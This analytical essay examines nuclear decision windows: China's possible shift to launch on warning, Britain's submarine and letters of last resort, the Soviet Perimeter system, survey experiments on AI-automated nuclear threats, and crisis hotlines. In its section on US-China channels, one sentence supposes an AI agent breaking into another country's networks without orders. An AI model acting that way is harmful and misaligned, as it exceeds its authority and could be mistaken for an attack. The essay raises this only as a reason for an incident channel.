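| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| China has built about 320 silos in three fields | Commercial satellite images, which also show work continuing |
| More than 100 of them hold missiles | The Pentagon's assessment; Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial images |
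| Five satellites and several large radars watch for missile launches | Mostly Pentagon assessments; China describes the satellites as telecommunications craft |
| Missiles in the new silos carry warheads in peacetime | Unknown |
| China's leaders have decided to launch on warning | Inference from equipment, exercises and military writings |

Analysts disagree about the last row. Cheng judges that China is "likely adopting" the posture, probably for some of its silos. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the warning systems, alerted forces and command arrangements for a rudimentary version, but does not appear to have made the shift. Kristensen and colleagues are more sceptical. They think the same equipment could let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without launching on warning, and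 that the sensors might one day serve a missile defence system. They also doubt that Xi, having purged the missile force's leaders, would give it warheads in normal times.

Chinese sources disagree on whether launch on warning is compatible with the country's promise of no first use. A 2013 military textbook quoted by Cheng describes launching after "truly ascertaining" that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way but before they explode, and treats this as compatible with the promise. The 2020 edition drops the passage but still calls for high alertness and rapid response. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate the promise and urged every nuclear state to abandon the practice. Asked about the loaded silos after the Pentagon's report came out, a ministry spokesman did not address the details and accused Washington of seeking a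 pretext for its own upgrades, according to The Edge Singapore.

The disagreement may be partly about timing. China could keep its warheads in storage in peacetime and switch to launch on warning only in a crisis. Peacetime false alarms would then be harmless. But Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide during the weeks when a false alarm is most believable, and the other side could see China putting its forces on alert beforehand.

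### How China would check a warning

China probably does not apply the American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, though it has the satellites and radars to do so, according to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026). They found that Chinese engineers work mostly on technical fixes, such as better filtering of infrared signals, and on software that merges data from many sensors into one verdict. One head of a missile-force research office drew praise for removing security measures that slowed command. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, such as missing a real attack.

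Merging the data reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But American officers exposed the false attack of November 1979 by looking at the satellites and radars separately, which an officer who sees only a combined score cannot do. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to tell real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time. It might, but leaders would then have to trust software that has no real examples of such a situation to learn from. Displaying each sensor's assessment beside the merged one would take hardly any extra time, and Richter and Tom would count it as a sign that China was keeping an independent check.

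Published articles are weak evidence about secret procedures. Some Chinese officers have clearly thought about the danger of false alarms. In 2021, an expert writing in the armed forces' newspaper cited those of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automating retaliation.

### Fear of losing the force

According to Zhang, the buildup happened because Chinese leaders stopped believing that enough of their missiles would survive. After 2011 they came to see the United States as their main adversary, and a force sized for the Soviet Union looked inadequate against American precision weapons and missile defences. The earlier formula, again with illustrative numbers, shows how quickly a small force can lose its value.

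| Situation | Missiles | Chance each survives | Chance each survivor gets past defences | Chance at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-hidden force, no defences | 20 | 10% | 100% | 88% |
| Defences stop half | 20 | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Better tracking as well | 20 | 2% | 50% | 18% |
| Many more missiles | 320 | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Launching early is the other way to avoid the outcome in the third row. If all 20 missiles left before the attack landed, at least one would almost certainly get through. An 85% chance of launching in time would be enough to bring the chance of at least one getting through back to 88%. That makes launch on warning tempting to a country with few missiles, although China is also adding missiles.

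Recent Chinese research fits this reading. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The researchers worry that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is a forecast, and no current American procedure is nearly that fast, but Chinese officers who believe it have a reason to speed up their own side.

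The silos are weaker evidence of a plan to launch early than they seem. At Karas's two warheads per silo, the United States would need 640 warheads to destroy 320 silos, or 38% of the roughly 1,670 it deploys for long-range use. If American planners could not tell which silos were loaded, they would have to use all 640 to be sure of hitting about 100 missiles. Silos therefore help a country that intends to retaliate only after being hit, as long as it has other forces that can strike back. The satellites and radars are stronger evidence because a country confident of riding out an attack would need them much less.

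### Prestige, the armed forces and a hedge

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that military threats are the main driver of China's nuclear buildup (*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, 2024). China did not build up quickly after Ronald Reagan launched his missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. American capabilities have improved gradually since then, while China began building three silo fields at once. Silos also cost more than decoys or manoeuvring warheads as a response to missile defence. Leading Chinese experts were still calling the old force largely credible shortly before foreign researchers found the silos.

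Zhao's own explanation is political. Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status in 2016, and according to Zhao, Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington accept China's political system and treat it with more respect. Xi also lifted earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear plans and left civilian experts with less influence, so officers could pursue programmes they wanted with little outside scrutiny.

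Zhang's history partly answers the point about 1983 and 2002. If Beijing did not regard the United States as its main adversary until after 2011, American missile defences would have mattered less to it before then. Zhao's other arguments are harder to answer, but they are more about the number of missiles than how fast China can launch them. He accepts that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming strike. Prestige also explains early warning poorly, since a government gains little status from satellites that it says are for telecommunications. The armed forces' interests explain it better, because officers who command silo missiles have good reason to want warning that would save their missiles.

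All of this is compatible with the hedging explanation. China may be acquiring the option of launching on warning without having decided to use it, much as several American administrations kept the option without relying on it. Even so, a leader who has the option will have officers asking for a decision within minutes of an alarm, a decision that would not arise if the leader could not launch that quickly.

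### Confidence and the length of the window

China's experience partly supports the view that a state keeps a long decision window while its leaders are confident that enough of their forces will survive. In the 1980s China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, yet its leaders did not rush to put missiles on alert. They were not planning mainly against Washington, and they had no early-warning system that would have let them launch on warning. The length of the window seems to depend both on leaders' confidence against the adversary they worry about most and on whether they have the technical means to launch faster. China's case alone cannot show how much each factor matters, especially since its leaders explain so little.

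China still has some of its old freedom to wait before launching. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that its long-range land-based missiles can carry just over 400 warheads. If about 100 of those are for missiles in the new silos, the other 300 or so are for older silos and for mobile launchers, many of which can be hidden. China also has six submarines that carry 12 missiles each, although Zhang sees real limits in the submarine force. A Chinese leader who trusted the mobile missiles and submarines to survive could ignore the deadline for launching the silo missiles, just as an American president could.

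That trust depends partly on decisions in Washington. Zhang expects China to size its buildup according to the missile defences and counterforce weapons (those meant to destroy nuclear forces) that the United States chooses to build. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, adds that American debates about the ability to disarm an opponent, and the official emphasis on damage limitation, have strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington prepares to fight a nuclear war. American officials reject that description. China has to choose its sensors and basing years before anyone knows how well American tracking will work, so fear that its forces will be found can shorten the time its leaders have to decide, even if the tracking turns out to be poor.

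## British and Soviet arrangements for retaliating later

A leader who expects to die before ordering retaliation has a reason to order it early. Britain and the Soviet Union both arranged for other people to retaliate if their leaders were killed.

### A submarine at sea and a sealed letter

Britain has kept a missile submarine on patrol at all times since April 1969, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), and only the prime minister can authorise the use of its missiles. The research institute SIPRI estimates that the submarine carries about 40 warheads. Britain has no land-based missiles that an incoming attack could destroy, so a prime minister warned of one can wait, because the submarine will be just as able to fire the next day.

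In a 1998 answer published by the UK Parliament, defence minister Lord Gilbert said the force was "at several days notice to fire" but that Britain could quickly increase its readiness. The missiles have had no assigned targets since 1994, according to *United Kingdom* (2019) by Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy on British nuclear command. SIPRI notes that crews could load targets in moments, so most of the several days' notice must have another cause, which the government has not explained. The 2026 guide does not mention notice to fire, and it is unclear whether the 1998 figure still holds.

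A British prime minister can wait before deciding because an attacker cannot find the submarine. This was also true during the Cold War, when the submarines were at high readiness, so the time to decide does not depend on the notice period. The notice period protects against a hasty order. If a prime minister ordered a launch in a panic, the crew would need days to carry it out, and the government could withdraw the order in that time.

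In a crisis the prime minister can shorten the notice in secret. An adversary can't tell a submarine that is getting ready underwater from one that isn't, so the change gives it little reason to start a re-alerting race. Crews on low alert might lose their skills, but Gower writes that on every patrol the submarine spends some time at very high readiness and the crew practises launches on dummy orders sent from Britain. He says the command system has never failed to deliver a test order in more than 50 years, though he used to help run it.

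The letter applies when nobody is left to give an order. Soon after taking office, each prime minister hears a briefing on the options and writes to the commander of each of the four submarines. The letters are kept in a safe inside another safe. A commander who suspects that an attack has destroyed the British government must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* says these include listening for radio transmissions. In a crisis the prime minister can also name deputies to make the decision if the prime minister dies, so the letter matters only if the deputies are dead or cut off too.

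Many common claims about the letters are hard to confirm. Forces News lists four possible instructions "as far as we know": retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or join American or Australian forces. Pashby (2026) reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 it held no documents on the options. Officials do not keep old letters, so historians will probably never learn what earlier prime ministers wrote. According to the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line (2024), the letters have become almost mythical and matter less than people assume.

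They may still matter a good deal to an attacker who hopes to kill the prime minister before any order goes out. In the attacker's eyes, the chance of retaliation is

*s[(1 − k)w + kℓ]*

where *s* is the chance that the submarine survives, *k* the chance that the attack kills or cuts off everyone who could give the order, *w* the chance that a surviving leader would order retaliation, and *ℓ* the chance that the letter leads to it. Suppose *s* is 95%, *k* is 80%, *w* is 90% and *ℓ* is 50%. The chance of retaliation is then 55%, compared with 17% if there were no letter. The attacker does not know what the letter says, so it adds to deterrence even if the prime minister has written "do not retaliate".

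The letter also removes a reason to hurry. Winnefeld's delayed order, which the president could cancel, is meant to ensure retaliation if the president dies. Gower says British officials would advise against such an order and tell a prime minister who had doubts to wait until "the last safe moment", because a cancellation might not reach the submarine in time. A British prime minister can wait because the letter already on board provides instructions in case the prime minister dies.

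The drawback is that the prime minister may have days to think about the letter but does not know who will attack, why, or what will be left to defend. The commander who opens it will know more, but will have no staff, no intelligence reports and nobody to consult. A prime minister who survives is much better placed, because advisers would have days in which they could establish what had happened and check any AI analysis of it.

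### What the British arrangement depends on

Britain's ability to retaliate later depends on the one submarine it has at sea. If an enemy had a 10% chance of finding any given submarine in time, Britain would have a 10% chance of losing its whole force at sea. The United States, with at least eight at sea, would have at most a 1 in 100 million chance of losing them all if the chances were independent. They would not be fully independent, since a breakthrough in tracking would endanger every submarine, but the American risk would still be much lower.

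The submarines are also old. The disarmament group BASIC (2018) warned that delays to their replacements and the unprecedented extension of their working lives could together interrupt the patrols. The government now expects the new class from the early 2030s. If the patrols stopped, a prime minister would again have to worry about losing the force in port.

For the letter to work, the crew must also be able to launch without a code from London. British missiles have no permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a launch until someone outside the submarine supplies a code. Gower infers that each submarine sails with everything it needs to fire. Two officers, neither of them the commander, must authenticate an ordinary launch order, but only procedure and discipline prevent an unauthorised launch.

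Robert Forsyth, a former Polaris submarine officer, described one unofficial safeguard in a reply to Gower's paper. He and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a "gaping hole" in British security. Officers willing to question an order could stop a mistaken launch, but they could also stop a retaliation that the prime minister intended. The two men also disagree about the letter's history. Forsyth says it was introduced after his time, while Gower traces the last-resort procedures to the first missile submarines.

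A commander could also open the letter by mistake if a technical fault or a conventional attack on transmitters cut off all contact. The checks make this unlikely, since a single ordinary broadcast from Britain would show that the country had survived. Several days' notice to fire would leave more time for contact to resume. In a crisis, though, the prime minister may already have shortened the notice, and a commander would more readily take silence to mean that Britain had been destroyed.

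### How Perimeter was supposed to work

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could respond. The historian David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear arose as NATO prepared to base Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Soviets responded with Perimeter, a back-up command system often called the Dead Hand.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how the Soviet system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and with American officials. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles, along with permission to act on its own. Equipment at the station would monitor for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, the station would send a launch order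 to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, so that the missiles would launch even if their crews were dead.

American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

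Accounts differ on whether a person had to approve the launch. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that nobody needed to push a button because light, radioactivity and pressure sensors would trigger the rockets. He said the system was off except in a crisis. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes his interview and one from 1993 with Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. According to Surikov, the head of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized".

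In other accounts, people staffed the bunker. Blair describes a small team that carried out mechanical steps while the rest of the process ran automatically. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, say that the system would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

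| Claim about Perimeter | Evidence | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Command rockets can relay launch orders | The 1984 test, which American intelligence tracked | Well supported |
| It stays off until a crisis | Korobushin and Blair agree | Fairly well supported |
| It is still in service | The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed this in 2011 | Reliable for 2011, less so for today |
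| Sensors can launch the missiles with no human involved | Korobushin says yes; Surikov says the trigger was never built | Doubtful |
| AI software runs it | Unconfirmed reports | No good evidence |

The last row comes from *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), which says the system's real capabilities are unknown. The most likely reading of the evidence is that the Soviet Union built the rockets and the radio network but left at least one step to officers. That would fit Surikov's account and the 1984 test, because the rockets could work without the automatic trigger. But Surikov and Korobushin were recalling secret work years later, and each had a personal stake in the story.

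### Whether Perimeter gave Soviet leaders more time

Some of Perimeter's designers and historians have defended it as a way to relieve the pressure to launch on warning. They argue that a leader facing an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and therefore no launch, but retaliation would follow a real attack even if the leader died.

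Korobushin's figures show how strong that pressure was. Soviet satellites could detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers considered it confirmed only after radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first warhead would land. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. That left just under 13 minutes to decide after radar confirmation. With Perimeter, the leader would have needed only to activate the system in that time and could have put off the decision to launch.

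Leonid Brezhnev might have welcomed that. In an interview published by Hines and colleagues, a General Staff officer recalled that Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required him to make a nuclear decision. Soviet secrecy also fits the argument, because a system can reassure the leaders who know about it even if it is too secret to deter the enemy. This is weak evidence, though, since the Soviet government kept most of its nuclear arrangements secret.

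The interviews suggest that Perimeter did not change Soviet plans much. Korobushin said that the command system's speed showed that Soviet forces were preparing to launch while an attack was in flight. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the leaders who understood the forces best did not believe they could ride out an attack and respond effectively. They preferred to strike first if war seemed certain, and saw launching under attack as a poor second choice. Perimeter could pass an order to surviving missiles but could not help the missiles survive. Britain's arrangement does both, since the submarine protects the missiles and the letter gives its commander instructions if the leader no longer can.

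Perimeter would also have been of limited use in a sudden alarm like the one in September 1983, even if it had been in service by then. If the system is normally off, the General Staff has to activate it during the alarm. No public source says how long that takes or whether surviving leaders can easily turn it off again.

### The risks of handing over the decision

RAND lists a false alarm from the Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an unintended nuclear war. Blair describes two conditions that must both be met before a launch, which seems to make this path very unlikely. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1% chance that communications with the General Staff fail and a 1% chance that the sensors wrongly report nuclear explosions. If the two faults are independent, both occur in one crisis in 10,000. If officers must also agree to launch, and would do so one time in ten, the risk falls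 to one in 100,000.

But the faults might share a cause. If a single event, such as an attack on a command post in a conventional war, had a 1% chance of producing both faults, the risk would be about 1% without the officers and 0.1% with them. These numbers are invented, but a difference like this is why it matters whether Surikov was right that the automatic trigger never entered service.

The system could also go wrong when every sensor worked. If one nuclear weapon exploded near Moscow and cut the lines to the General Staff, both conditions would be true while the leaders were still alive. They might have wanted a limited response, or none, but Perimeter was built for a massive one. This could happen in a regional war, where a leader still in contact might have had hours to decide.

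The American arrangement relied more on people and less on machines. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Commanders can notice things that a machine's designers didn't think to measure. But giving authority to more people also creates more chances for one of them to misjudge the situation or act without permission.

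### Do automated threats deter better?

A leader might accept these risks if automation made a threat much more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, chosen at random, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

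The table shows the difference that automation made, compared with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down; strong opposition was 20% instead of 10.9% | No significant change | Support down about 9 points |
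| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

Participants in the first experiment were told that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two experiments left that sentence out, which made them a harder test. Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, whether automated or not.

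*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) concludes that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. Members of Parliament were also more willing to back down, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have found backing down from an automated threat easier to justify to voters.

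A rough calculation shows whether the gain would be worth the risk to the country making the threat. Let *V* be the value to Russia of NATO staying out, and *L* the loss from an accidental nuclear war. Automation pays only if

*L / V < gain in the chance that NATO stays out / added chance of an accident*

Suppose, generously, that a 9-point fall in support among members of Parliament means a 9-point rise in the chance that NATO stays out. The members put the increase in accident risk at 1.6 points, so automation would make sense only for a Russian leader who thought nuclear war was less than about 5.6 times as bad as fighting NATO over Estonia. The accident figure is an opinion, and statistically it could be zero. But even if the increase were 0.1 points, nuclear war would have to be less than 90 times as bad. The measured gain does not seem large enough to justify the risk.

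The experiments tested threats meant to protect a conquest, which are hard to believe because carrying them out would be close to suicidal. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, so automating it would add less credibility, while a false activation would be just as disastrous. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, have called for an American dead hand because faster weapons leave less time to respond. A British-style letter would address that concern without letting a machine order a launch, provided the country has submarines that an enemy cannot find.

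## Hotlines between governments

The arrangements described so far change what a country does with its own forces. A hotline, which directly links two governments or their armed forces, depends on the adversary too. The adversary can use it to explain its actions before a leader decides how to respond, for instance by saying that a launch was an accident, which radar cannot detect. The link may also make waiting seem safer, because a leader who is exchanging messages with the other side has some reason to think they want to avoid war. A hotline does not slow a missile or extend the deadline for launching missiles from silos.

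### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours. The hotline cut that to minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Both governments had proposed versions of it by the summer of 1962, but the talks stalled until the crisis made the need for it clear.

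The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* on 20 June 1963. It requires each government to keep its end of the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but it does not require them to reply. The main circuit was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated.

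The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried printed text, not calls on a red telephone. The two governments chose text because they feared that leaders on a telephone would lose their tempers, phrase things badly or decide too fast, and that interpreters would make mistakes. A leader can read a text twice and show it to advisers before replying.

The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to the U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note*. It was from Premier Alexei Kosygin and arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. President Lyndon Johnson's reply reached Moscow exactly an hour later, according to the note to *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). By 10 June the two sides had exchanged 20 messages. The times below are for the three exchanges of the last morning. They are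 in Washington time and come from the department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Kosygin's message leaves Moscow | Johnson has it in English | Johnson approves a reply | Reply leaves Washington | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | 9:05 | 9:30 | 9:39 | 51 minutes |
| 9:44 | 10:05 | 10:50 | 10:58 | 74 minutes |
| 11:31 | 11:43 | 11:54 | 11:58 | 27 minutes |

Kosygin's first message that morning threatened action "including military" if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. American documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* describe how Johnson's advisers used the time. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, read the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". One official left to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Richard Helms, the CIA director, tried to get news from friendly countries that still had embassies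 in Damascus. Johnson sent a calm reply but also turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, where Soviet submarines were bound to notice. The tension eased after televised proceedings at the United Nations showed that Israel considered the ceasefire to be in effect.

These exchanges would have been too slow for a missile attack. Kosygin's messages took 12 to 21 minutes to travel from the machine in Moscow and reach the president in English. On Blair's timeline the president has to choose by minute 17, so even at the fastest speed, Moscow would have had to send an explanation of an accidental launch within five minutes of the launch. The president would not have had time to ask a question and get an answer. Winnefeld's delayed order moves the deadline to minute 24, which would have given Moscow 12 minutes to send its explanation. A president willing to ride out the attack could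 have kept waiting for the message even after the warheads were due.

The equipment is faster now. A 1971 agreement moved the line to satellites, which came into use in 1978. The two governments added fax in 1986 and, more recently, e-mail, chat and video. Translation took six to eight minutes a message in 1967. An AI system could now produce a draft in seconds, though someone would still need to check the decisive word, as Thompson did. Faster equipment and translation would have saved only part of the time between messages in 1967, because Johnson and his advisers spent 11 to 45 minutes settling each reply.

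On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and about the American aircraft he had sent to the scene. Kosygin learned of the attack from this message, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson called this a very successful use of the line. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that month that the line had served the purpose for which it was invented, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*.

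The other message concerned aircraft carriers. Soviet media had accused the United States of taking part in the war, and on 6 June Johnson reminded Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had indeed been following the carriers since 2 June and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel, according to the note to Johnson's *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). American diplomats had already complained about the accusation, with little effect. After Johnson's message, Moscow questioned its ships and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already checked.

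Simon and Simon point out that the hotline was not used from 12 May to 4 June 1967, while the crisis was growing and a message might have helped to prevent the war. They suspect that Soviet officials drafted the message of 5 June before the fighting began, to gain time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the machine beforehand and asked how it worked, and his message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. These details suggest that the message was drafted early, but Simon and Simon accept that Kosygin may simply have been badly informed.

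On 6 June the leaders' messages were also poorly coordinated with their diplomats' work. While Johnson waited more than eight hours for an answer about ceasefire terms, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire without the Israeli withdrawal that Kosygin wanted. Simon and Simon conclude that the line is a poor channel for negotiation and works badly when a government's diplomats cannot keep up with it.

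President Richard Nixon used the Washington–Moscow line in 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, and again in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. The official American history covers the 1973 use in a single sentence, and only the 1967 messages are readily available to scholars. Neither government has published a full list of uses, so most judgments about the line are based on the messages sent during the Six-Day War of 1967.

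Since 1988 the two countries have also run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices under arms control and similar agreements. Such notices can prevent a false alarm only if they reach early-warning operators, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not reach the operators in Russia.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China opened a line between their leaders in June 1998. The main difficulty since then has been getting someone to answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese counterparts who did not take their calls. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said China declined.

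There are at least two plausible reasons for the silence. A Chinese officer may lack the authority to speak until the leadership has settled its position. China also objects to American patrols near its coast and may not want to make them feel safer by promising to answer the phone. More equipment would solve neither problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports that David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 that hotlines depend heavily on authority granted in advance, trust and matching incentives.

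Contact between the US and Chinese militaries has improved since 2023. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen military communications, and US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with China's defence minister in April 2024 (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). This channel could matter in a crisis if, for example, one side's AI agent broke into the other's networks without orders and the intrusion looked like the start of an attack.

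Chinese and American military officials held the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), adds that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Neither account mentions a signature on the memorandum. Later that month officers met in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

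Such meetings help because the participants learn whom to call and what the other side considers normal. But the November talks in Washington were between a Pentagon director and a Chinese senior colonel, neither of whom would decide how to respond to an attack. Regular talks in calm periods are also weak evidence that Beijing would answer a call during a crisis.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their armies' directors general of military operations. In 2004 they agreed to update it and to add another between senior officials in their foreign ministries. As of 2020 they had no direct link between their nuclear command authorities.

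On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile flew for about seven minutes and hit the boundary wall of a small house (The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’*). India first announced the accident on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance (DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022)). An Indian inquiry later blamed human error, and the air force dismissed three officers (Kadidal's *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*).

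Accounts differ on whether India used the military hotline. People familiar with the matter told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that it did not, and that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but stopped because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. A retired Indian officer quoted in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile* believed that India had called soon after the launch, but The Wire could not confirm this. Pakistani officials complained of more than 24 hours of silence, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. It is more likely that India did not call, because Pakistan had little reason to invent that complaint when the accident already embarrassed India.

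A call would probably have come too late to explain the missile before it landed, because an officer would have had less than seven minutes to notice the mistake, get permission and reach the right person. A call would have been useful afterwards, while Pakistan was considering how to respond. Pakistani officers seem to have relied on their own judgment during that period, much as Petrov did in 1983. It also helped that the missile was alone and carried no warhead, and that a recent ceasefire between the two countries was holding. An Indian government lawyer later told a court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

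The same military line helped end a war in 2025. That April, an armed group killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries struck each other's military bases between 6 and 10 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart (Business Today, *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts*, 2025). They agreed to stop firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m., 85 minutes after the call (VOV World, 2025). Within hours each side accused the other of breaking the agreement (Michigan Public, *India and Pakistan accuse each other of violating ceasefire*, 2025). The two officers spoke again by hotline on 12 May (Dawn, *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire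 in 1st round of talks*, 2025) and planned another round of talks within 48 hours.

Indian officials credited the direct call with ending the fighting. President Donald Trump credited American mediation, and his secretary of state said that he and the vice president had been in touch with top officials on both sides, as Joles and Kuchay (2025) reported. Both accounts could be right. American pressure may explain why the two governments were ready to stop, while the call let officers who could pass the order straight to their forces settle exactly what would stop and when. The line had existed throughout the four days of conflict, so having it was not enough to stop the fighting.

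### Whether the lines or the leaders kept the peace

Leaders use hotlines most when they already want restraint, which makes the lines look more effective than they are. Suppose that in half of all crises the leaders want to avoid war, use the hotline 80% of the time, and have a 95% chance of a peaceful ending whether they use it or not. In the other half, they are less cautious, use the hotline 20% of the time, and have a 60% chance of peace either way. Overall, 88% of the crises with hotline messages would end peacefully, compared with 67% of those without. The hotline would seem to raise the chance of peace by 21 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect.

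A more informative test is whether a particular message told someone something new and changed what they did. The message about the *Liberty* passes this test, because Kosygin had not heard of the attack and acted on the news. So does the message about the carriers. The exchange of 10 June is harder to judge, since the fighting was already dying down and Johnson was pressing Israel by other means. The call of May 2025 probably brought the ceasefire forward, because it was faster for the armies than going through diplomats, but both governments had already moved towards stopping.

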